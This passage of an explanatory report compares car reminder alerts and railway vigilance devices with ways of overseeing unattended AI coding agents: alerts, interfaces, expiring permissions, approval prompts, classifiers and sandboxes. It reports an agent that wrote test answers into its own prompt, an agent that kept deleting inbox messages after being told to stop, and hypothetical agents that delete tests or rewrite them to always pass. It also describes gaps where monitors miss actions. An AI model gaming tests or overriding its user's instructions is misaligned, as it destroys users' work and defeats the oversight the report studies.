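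The alerts were also easy to miss or misread. In nine of the 12 cars, the alert sounded the same as one the driver hears regularly, such as the seat-belt reminder or the chime for shifting into park. The Toyota Camry shows its message for about six seconds, according to its manual. Some cars displayed only "Check rear seats", which, as Prasad and Snyder point out, a driver could mistake for a warning about a mechanical fault. Drivers could permanently switch off every one of the systems, and only the Ford later reminded them that it was off.

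Other technology avoids some of these problems. The U.S. Department of Transportation describes 2020 tests of seven kinds of device, including a chest clip, a pressure pad, a phone app and radar. A radar or motion sensor detects the child directly, so a fuel stop need not affect it. According to its manual, the Hyundai Tucson in Prasad and Snyder's study monitors for movement for up to eight hours after the driver locks it, and sounds the horn for about 25 seconds if it detects any. Prasad and Snyder did not test this feature, and a sleeping child might not move enough to trigger such a sensor.

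Where the alert reaches the driver also matters. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, published a protocol in 2022 that awards points for alerts outside the car once the engine is off, but not for alerts inside it. A driver who has forgotten a child is about to walk away and will soon be unable to see a message on the dashboard.

### Have the car alerts saved lives?

Prasad and Snyder did not try to measure whether the alerts prevent deaths. The number of car models with reminders grew fivefold in four years to more than 215, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2023). Members of this carmakers' group had promised in 2019 to fit reminders to most new cars by 2025. Null counted an average of 39 hot-car deaths a year from 1998 to 2019 and 28 a year from 2020 to 2023. But his latest total implies 74 deaths in 2024 and 2025 together, or 37 a year, close to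 the 1998–2019 average.

These totals can't show whether the reminders work. The pandemic kept many parents at home in 2020 and 2021, which could explain much of the drop. Most cars on the road were built before reminders became common, so even a perfect system would have had a limited effect so far. And only about half of the deaths involve a caregiver who forgot the child. A fair test would compare similar families with and without an alert in their cars.

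Alerts don't prevent every death. *After Years of Delay, Blumenthal Demands U.S. DOT Finalize Rule* (2026), from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, cites at least 14 deaths in cars with end-of-trip reminders. We can't turn that number into a failure rate without knowing how many children rode in such cars and how many of the 14 had been forgotten. Most drivers who heard the alert and went back for a child would not appear in any record.

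In 2021, Congress gave NHTSA until November 2023 to issue a final rule requiring alerts in new cars. By June 2026, according to Blumenthal's office, the agency had not proposed one. Kids and Car Safety's *Hot Car Technology* notes that NHTSA also missed its own later estimate of April 2025 for a proposal. Blumenthal and safety campaigners want the rule to require a sensor that detects the child, since door-based reminders don't sense whether anyone is there. Italy and Israel already require reminder devices for young children in cars.

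### Too many alerts

An alert that sounds on every trip is nearly always unnecessary. The rough estimate from the 2014 survey was one forgotten child in 10,000 trips. If that is right, a parent who drives a child once a day would hear about 10,000 alerts, over 27 years, for each one she needed. She would actually hear more, because a shopping bag on the back seat also sets off the alert. In some of the cars that Prasad and Snyder tested, it sounds even after the child has got out.

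Hospital staff who hear many alarms that require no action may respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called *alarm fatigue*. The same can happen with a silent cue, as Dismukes found with his sticky note. People who use agents already face many requests. In Anthropic's test, professionals missed most of the dangerous commands they were asked to approve, though fatigue may not have been the reason.

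Alerts from agents could become excessive. Six agents that each report every ten minutes send 36 messages an hour. If each agent goes wrong once in ten hours, together they produce 0.6 faults an hour, so only one message in 60 is the first after a new fault. If the agents are a hundred times more reliable, only one message in 6,000 is. Making agents more reliable therefore makes their messages easier to ignore, unless the agents also send fewer of them.

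The software could send only the messages that require a decision and keep the rest for when the user opens the window. In *Calm Agent*, Jin and colleagues similarly suggest that questions that can wait should stay quietly available, and only urgent ones should trigger a strong signal. They also warn against software that learns from what users ignore. A user might ignore a notification because she is giving a presentation, not because she wants fewer of them.

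### What makes an agent's message work

The faults in the car alerts suggest how an agent should alert a developer. Its message should have its own sound and include the name of the run and what she needs to do. It should go to a device she has with her, such as her phone or watch when she is in a meeting, rather than the laptop on her desk. It should stay visible until she has dealt with it, because otherwise she has to remember any alert she puts off.

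Timing matters too. Dismukes cites studies in which people found it easier to switch tasks after completing a step than in the middle of one. Dodhia and Dismukes's "End of interruption" message, which brought most students back to their work, came at such a break. A message sent as the developer's meeting ends would reach her when she is free to act.

Holding a message until a break can let the agent do more damage. Suppose a question arrives at 10:35 and the meeting ends at 11:00. If the agent has stopped to wait for an answer, it loses 25 minutes, but if it is still deleting tests, she has 25 more minutes of deletions to undo. So the software should hold back a message only when the agent has paused or the matter is harmless. It also has to predict when the break will come. A calendar would give the scheduled end of the meeting, though meetings often overrun.

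### What a message cannot reveal

Most notifications go out when a run finishes, the agent has a question, or the software detects an error. These don't help if the agent has misunderstood the task and is working steadily on the wrong thing.

Suppose 10 runs in 100 go wrong, and the software detects the error in six of them. The developer gets six error messages and 94 messages that read "Task finished". Four of those 94 runs also went wrong, but their messages are identical to the other 90. If she opens only the runs with error messages, she will deal with all six and miss the other four. She may also come to trust the messages more, because every error she knows about came with a warning.

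The messages would have to contain facts she can compare with what she asked for. More reminders to read the current ones would not help, because they leave those facts out. At half past ten, a message might read "212 tests moved, 40 deleted, 148 to go". She knows she didn't ask for any deletions, so the number 40 is enough to bring her back, even if the software hasn't recognised them as an error. The same facts would be useful in the final message, but by then the agent might have deleted a hundred tests.

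She could also choose the warning signs herself before the run starts, for instance by asking for an alert if the number of tests falls. Such an alert would be rare, so she would be less likely to ignore it. But it would cover only the faults she had thought of. For example, it would miss an agent that kept every test but changed each one so that it always passed.

Another advantage of regular messages is that a missing one can be a sign of a problem. If an update is due every half hour and none arrives, the agent may have crashed or lost its connection. But someone has to notice the missing update and, unlike the mother in the Sydney inquest, look into it.

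### Making a check quicker

People may also be more willing to return if checking takes less effort. Jin and colleagues mention a model of visual attention in which people look at something more when it stands out, when looking is easy, when they expect to see something new, and when the information matters to them. A reliable agent in a hidden window doesn't stand out, takes effort to look at, and gives people little reason to expect anything new. Better interfaces can make it more noticeable and easier to check.

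In *Calm Agent*, Jin and colleagues propose interfaces that people visit briefly and often. On a visit, a user can *delegate* by setting or revising a goal in words, *adjust* something with a button or slider, or *check* the current state without giving any instruction. To support all three, the software records each task's goal, constraints, current state, available actions and history, so the user doesn't have to reconstruct them from a long conversation. If the software can't establish a task's state, the interface should make that clear.

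The Orvlet prototype shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen, with its status and one main button. After three seconds without activity, the label turns semi-transparent. If the agent needs information, a question appears at the edge of the screen and stays until the user reads or dismisses it.

Orvlet should make returning easier for a user who remembers to look. It may help less if the user has forgotten, because a faded label in a familiar place is much like Dismukes's sticky note. Jin and colleagues recognise the tension between protecting people's attention and getting it when necessary, but they did not test the prototype with users. In their examples, such as playing music and comparing share prices, an unnoticed mistake does little harm. An interface for an agent that can delete files should probably be more noticeable.

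AgentGUI shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office, with separate views of its actions, files and use of time. Zhao and colleagues found that participants answered questions about a run in 38% less time with AgentGUI than with the standard dashboard. They saved the most time on questions about what files the agent had produced. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93%, though one participant's score of 50% with the standard dashboard accounts for some of the difference. Participants also reported less mental effort and frustration.

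The runs in the study lasted 19 to 40 minutes, and both interfaces contained the same information. Participants got guidance on where to find it, so the study measured how fast people can look something up when they know what they are looking for. In one run, the agent broke its instructions by writing the answers to the practice questions into its own prompt, and it scored 100% on those questions but 42% on the real test. Finding a fault like that is harder than answering set questions about a run, and the study did not test whether people would notice it unprompted.

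AgentGUI also has an automated manager, a second AI system that can review a run. It breaks the task into criteria, looks for evidence in the agent's log and files, and then either marks the task as solved or tells the agent what is missing. Zhao and colleagues tested it on agents that had to produce 15 files from a fictional patient's records, with 50 runs for each of four sizes of model:

| Size of the agent's model (billions of parameters) | Completed before the review | Completed after it |
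|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 26% |
| 2 | 54% | 70% |
| 4 | 44% | 78% |
| 9 | 92% | 98% |

The reviews used less than 1% of the computing tokens. However, the scoring checked only whether the files existed, not whether their contents were right. A manager that is good at spotting missing files might still overlook errors inside the files.

The manager can run at set intervals, so it doesn't depend on the developer's memory. But Zhao and colleagues describe these automatic reviews as happening only when an agent is idle and its task isn't yet marked as solved. An agent that was deleting tests wouldn't be reviewed until it stopped, unless the developer remembered to ask for a review.

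## What protects a run when nobody comes back?

Plans, reminders and alerts depend on the developer acting on them, and sometimes she won't. If she starts her agent at ten and forgets it until half past two, the damage depends on what the software lets the agent do in the meantime.

### Limits on time, money and actions

The simplest protection is a fixed limit. The software stops the agent after, say, two hours, $20 of spending or 500 actions. A limit takes seconds to set, but it has to be high enough for a normal run to finish, so it mainly catches agents that are stuck or repeating themselves. Time and money are also poor measures of harm, because an agent can delete a customer's data in a second for less than a cent.

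A limit on the harmful action itself is tighter. If the software stops the agent once the number of tests has fallen by five, the developer loses about five tests however long she is away. But like an alert on the same number, the limit covers only faults she thought of.

Claude Code's auto mode, a setting that automatically blocks risky actions, stops the agent and asks the user to step in after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). If the agent is running without a user interface, auto mode ends the run.

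Software outside the agent has to enforce any limits on an unattended run, because an agent can ignore instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

### A permission that runs out

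An expiring permission lets a run continue for as long as someone keeps coming back to it. The developer lets the agent work for 30 minutes, and each time she checks on it she can allow another 30. If she doesn't, the agent stops and waits, so it can't work unattended for more than 30 minutes.

The drawback of a time-limited permission is that the agent sits idle until someone notices it has stopped. In the long lapse from the earlier estimates, she checks at 10:30 and next thinks of the agent at 14:30. With a 30-minute permission, the agent stops at 11:00 and does nothing for three and a half hours, whereas without one it works unwatched for four hours.

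If faults occur at a rate of f per minute, and each adds k minutes of repair for every minute the agent works on, then L minutes of unwatched work add fkL²/2 minutes of repair on average. (The agent produces fL faults, and each runs for L/2 minutes on average.) That gives:

| How often a fault occurs | Repair added by each minute of delay | Average repair after 4 hours unwatched | Average repair after 30 minutes unwatched |
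|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 3 minutes | 144 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 3 minutes | 1.4 minutes | About a second |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 300 minutes | 144 minutes | 2 minutes |

For the first and last agents, the permission saves the developer about 142 minutes of repair and delays her results by 210 minutes. That is worth it if she values a minute of the agent's time at less than about 40 seconds of her own. For the middle agent, the permission would save her less than a minute and a half, with the same delay.

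Ordinary lateness also leaves the agent idle. If she is five minutes late for every check, the agent works for 30 minutes and then sits idle for five. She could avoid this with a 45-minute permission and half-hourly checks, but then the agent could work unattended for 45 minutes. Overnight runs are harder to handle. An agent with a 30-minute permission that starts at 5 p.m. would be idle by 5:30, and a permission that lasts until morning protects very little.

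An agent also has to stop safely. If it halts halfway through replacing a database, it could leave the database unusable, so it should finish or undo the current step before stopping.

### Dead-man's handles and vigilance pedals

Railways have used expiring permissions for decades, on a much shorter timescale. With a traditional dead-man's handle, the train runs only while the driver holds it down. But the weight of an unconscious driver can also hold the handle down, so later devices required repeated action. *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (Peter, Fuchs and colleagues, 1983) describes the German version, in which the driver keeps a pedal or button pressed but must release it briefly at least every 35 seconds. After 30 seconds without a release, a lamp lights. A horn sounds after 32.5 seconds, and the train brakes automatically after 35.

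Drivers soon learn to do this without thinking. Peter and colleagues interviewed about 50 of them, who said they operated the device "instinctively" after a couple of days and that it was "second nature" after several months. Most settled into releasing the pedal every 10 to 20 seconds, so they rarely saw the lamp. Some described drivers who had their eyes closed or were snoring but still worked the pedal a few times before the horn sounded.

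Peter and colleagues then recorded the brain activity of people operating a simulated device in a dark, silent room. Some recordings showed drowsiness and even light sleep between releases. Each release came with a brief arousal, after which the person could become drowsy or fall asleep again. These were sample recordings of people with nothing else to do, and Peter and colleagues said the recordings did not allow general conclusions. But they do show that someone can operate the device correctly without staying alert.

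The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reached a similar view after two freight trains collided near Sugar Valley, Georgia, in August 1990, killing three people. One engineer had passed a stop signal because he was asleep, distracted or inattentive. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1991) concludes that he could have reset his locomotive's alerter, a similar device, "by reflex action without conscious thought". This was an inference, since nobody could observe his state of mind. The NTSB wanted the industry to study alerters that require some thought to reset. It later reported that, by August 1997, the Federal Railroad Administration had begun researching how to stop engineers resetting alerters while dozing.

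A more recent experiment, *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues, 2024), found no sign that engineers get used to the alerter. Nine engineers each spent up to six hours in a simulator. They answered the alerter in 3.7 seconds on average and did not become slower. But they were driving an unfamiliar route while researchers watched, which probably kept them attentive. Speed is also a weak test of attention, because a quick response can be a reflex. Ozdemir and colleagues cite an Italian study in which experienced drivers kept a finger on the acknowledgement button, and many pressed it without looking at the display to see what the alert meant.

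Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, used a simulator to test two devices that observe locomotive engineers directly, a fixed camera and a pair of eye-tracking glasses. Neither was reliable enough for real use. The camera lost sight of engineers' faces when they moved or stood up, which they did more as they tired. The glasses slipped, and lost track of one person's pupils for five minutes.

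The railway evidence is more encouraging for agents than it may look, because a developer who has forgotten her agent isn't there to renew its permission by reflex, as a driver sitting at the pedal can. The permission runs out as intended. She could still renew it by reflex if all it took was tapping a notification on her phone during the meeting. It would be safer to put the renewal button beside the agent's log and ask her something she can answer only by reading the log, such as how many tests the agent has deleted.

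Only a person should be able to renew the permission. In August 2014 a freight crew fell asleep near Hoxie, Arkansas, and their train hit another, killing both of them and seriously injuring the other crew. According to NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains*, an automatic system for sounding the horn had kept the train's alerter from detecting that the crew was unresponsive. Similarly, an agent may keep running after its developer has left if a program's activity can count as a sign that she is present.

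### Asking before an action that is hard to undo

An agent can also work freely until it reaches a step that would be hard to reverse, then stop and ask. If nobody answers, nothing irreversible happens. The drawback is again waiting, but only at the steps that matter most. This may suit many users. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected occurred.

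The protection weakens if requests come too often. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid professionals, participants blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence because a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they have something substantial to read.

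Even the fresh reviewers missed five out of six dangerous commands, so asking less often isn't enough. The wording of the request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a setup script also approves everything inside the script. A request that stated the effect, such as "Delete 40 tests?", would be much easier to judge.

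Letting people write standing rules may not help either. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, one relied on an automated reviewer, and one set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

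The group with rules saw fewer requests (10.9 on average instead of 18), but the share of excessive actions it stopped was 20 percentage points lower than in the group that had to review every action, and 14.5 points lower than with the automated reviewer. People had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then said yes when asked. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. A day with 18 requests is short, so reviewing every action might work less well over hundreds of requests. For someone who may forget the run, "never" is the safest setting for any action they can't undo.

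### Letting software review the actions

Auto mode replaces most permission requests with a second AI model, the classifier, which allows or blocks each action. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve something it shouldn't. A quick first stage allows most actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders the ones the first flags. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue, so the run doesn't have to wait for the developer.

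Anthropic compared auto mode with human review in two ways. It gave the classifier the same dangerous commands it had shown the 1,053 testers. It also used a model to grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, looking for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested:

| | Human review | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands blocked, out of 1,053 | 143 (13.6%) | 937 (89%) |
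| Blocked by this reviewer and missed by the other | 6 | 800 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Together, the classifier and the human testers would have blocked 943 commands, so the testers added less than one percentage point to what the classifier caught by itself. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Users in the real sessions had chosen their own mode, so those who reviewed by hand may have been doing different work from those who didn't.

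The commands in the experiment were also "clearly dangerous". In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and it let 17% through. It mistakenly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

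Outside researchers have found similar weaknesses. According to Yan, automated permission systems tested in an earlier benchmark, AmPermBench, missed some excessive actions when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the benchmark's 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and restarting services. The checkers did better when the limits of the user's permission were explicit. The developer could therefore help by writing "move the tests and delete none" instead of "sort out the tests".

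Auto mode might still not protect her tests. In the design that Anthropic described in March, edits to files inside the project skip the classifier because the user can review them later in the project's saved history. If an agent removed 40 tests by editing the test files, the change would go unreviewed unless someone came back and checked that history.

### Work that can be undone

If the developer can reverse everything an agent does, she mostly just loses time when she forgets about it. A *sandbox* is a restricted area in which an agent can work without reaching anything else. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes one that enforces limits that the user controls on files and network access.

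*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions from OpenAI's own use. Agents took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. An automated reviewer considered the other 720, which would otherwise all have interrupted someone, and denied seven. The agents then found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. OpenAI reported these figures itself, and they don't show whether the reviewer was right to approve the other 713.

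A sandbox contains damage but doesn't repair it, so the developer also needs backups or saved versions of whatever is inside. These can also let her check less often. With a two-minute check and a fault every ten hours, the best interval between checks was 28 minutes if each minute of delay added three minutes of repair. If saved versions cut those three minutes to 0.3, the best interval rises to 89 minutes.

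The agent can also hold its finished work as a draft. Programmers do this with *pull requests*, proposed changes that stay out of the main program until someone accepts them. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a check for pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. A project's owners can set how many people must approve a change to each part of the program, and which parts Claude may approve changes to. If the migration ends as a pull request that requires human approval, the developer can forget it for a week and the missing tests will still be in the main program.

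Leaving work as a draft protects only against forgetting to check it. When she reads the pull request, she may still miss the deletions, just as most participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed the silent defects. Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, take effect at once and can't wait in a draft. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) also points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. Such actions need approval beforehand or an outright ban.

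### Asking someone else to watch

The developer could ask a colleague to check the run if she doesn't. If each of them independently misses 5% of checks, both will miss the same one only once in 400. But two people in the same budget meeting are likely to forget together. Both crew members on the train at Hoxie were asleep. At Sugar Valley, the NTSB also blamed the conductor for not monitoring the engineer, and the brakeman and flagman for not telling him to stop. A colleague elsewhere, with a set time to look, would be a better choice. The colleague also needs to be able to act on what they find. Data & Society recommends making people responsible for oversight only if they are also given the time, training, authority and expertise it requires.

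Another AI system could watch the run instead, if it keeps watching. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 tasks on imitation websites, such as reporting when a share price reaches $500. Most tasks lasted up to ten minutes. In 20 tasks, the event never happened and the agent had to wait until the end.

They gave agents one of two tools. With the first, an agent could only pause for a chosen time and then look again. With the second, it named the event it was waiting for, and a simple program compared the page with its earlier state once a second. The program consulted the AI model only when something had changed. The strongest model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, got these results:

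| | Pausing and looking again | Waiting for a named event |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 68% | 75% |
| Tasks that required little more than watching | 76% | 92% |
| Tasks that also required action, such as opening messages | 60% | 50% |
| Kept waiting when the event never came | 70% | 95% |
| Median time to respond, when successful | 42 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Median cost | $1.17 | $0.23 |
| Tasks completed when stretched to 40 minutes | 56% | 69% |
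| Median cost when stretched to 40 minutes | $4.65 | $0.48 |

A response within a minute is far quicker than the average delay of 17 minutes for half-hourly checks in the earlier model. But in the longer tasks, most failures with the first tool came from agents that gave up too early. One task cost $31.15, so an agent that watches also needs a spending limit.

OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better. The harder problem is that every task named the event to look for. An agent could probably tell the developer when the number of tests falls, but these results don't show whether it would notice a mistake that nobody had described. If it missed one, a permission that expires would limit the damage.

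### What Claude Code and Codex offered in late 2026

Both products combine several of these protections, according to their makers:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves | Most file edits, commands and network access, in Manual mode | Actions outside the sandbox, in Default mode |
| Software reviews | Auto mode | Auto-review |
| No routine approval | "Bypass permissions" mode | Full Access mode |
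| Sandbox | Available | Available, with file and network limits |

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode by default in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. It recommends bypassing permissions only in isolated environments. Users can also add rules that block a particular tool or make Claude Code ask before using it, and these rules apply in every mode.

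These modes all determine which actions an agent may take without asking, so none of them alone would stop the developer's agent at 11:00 because she had not come back.
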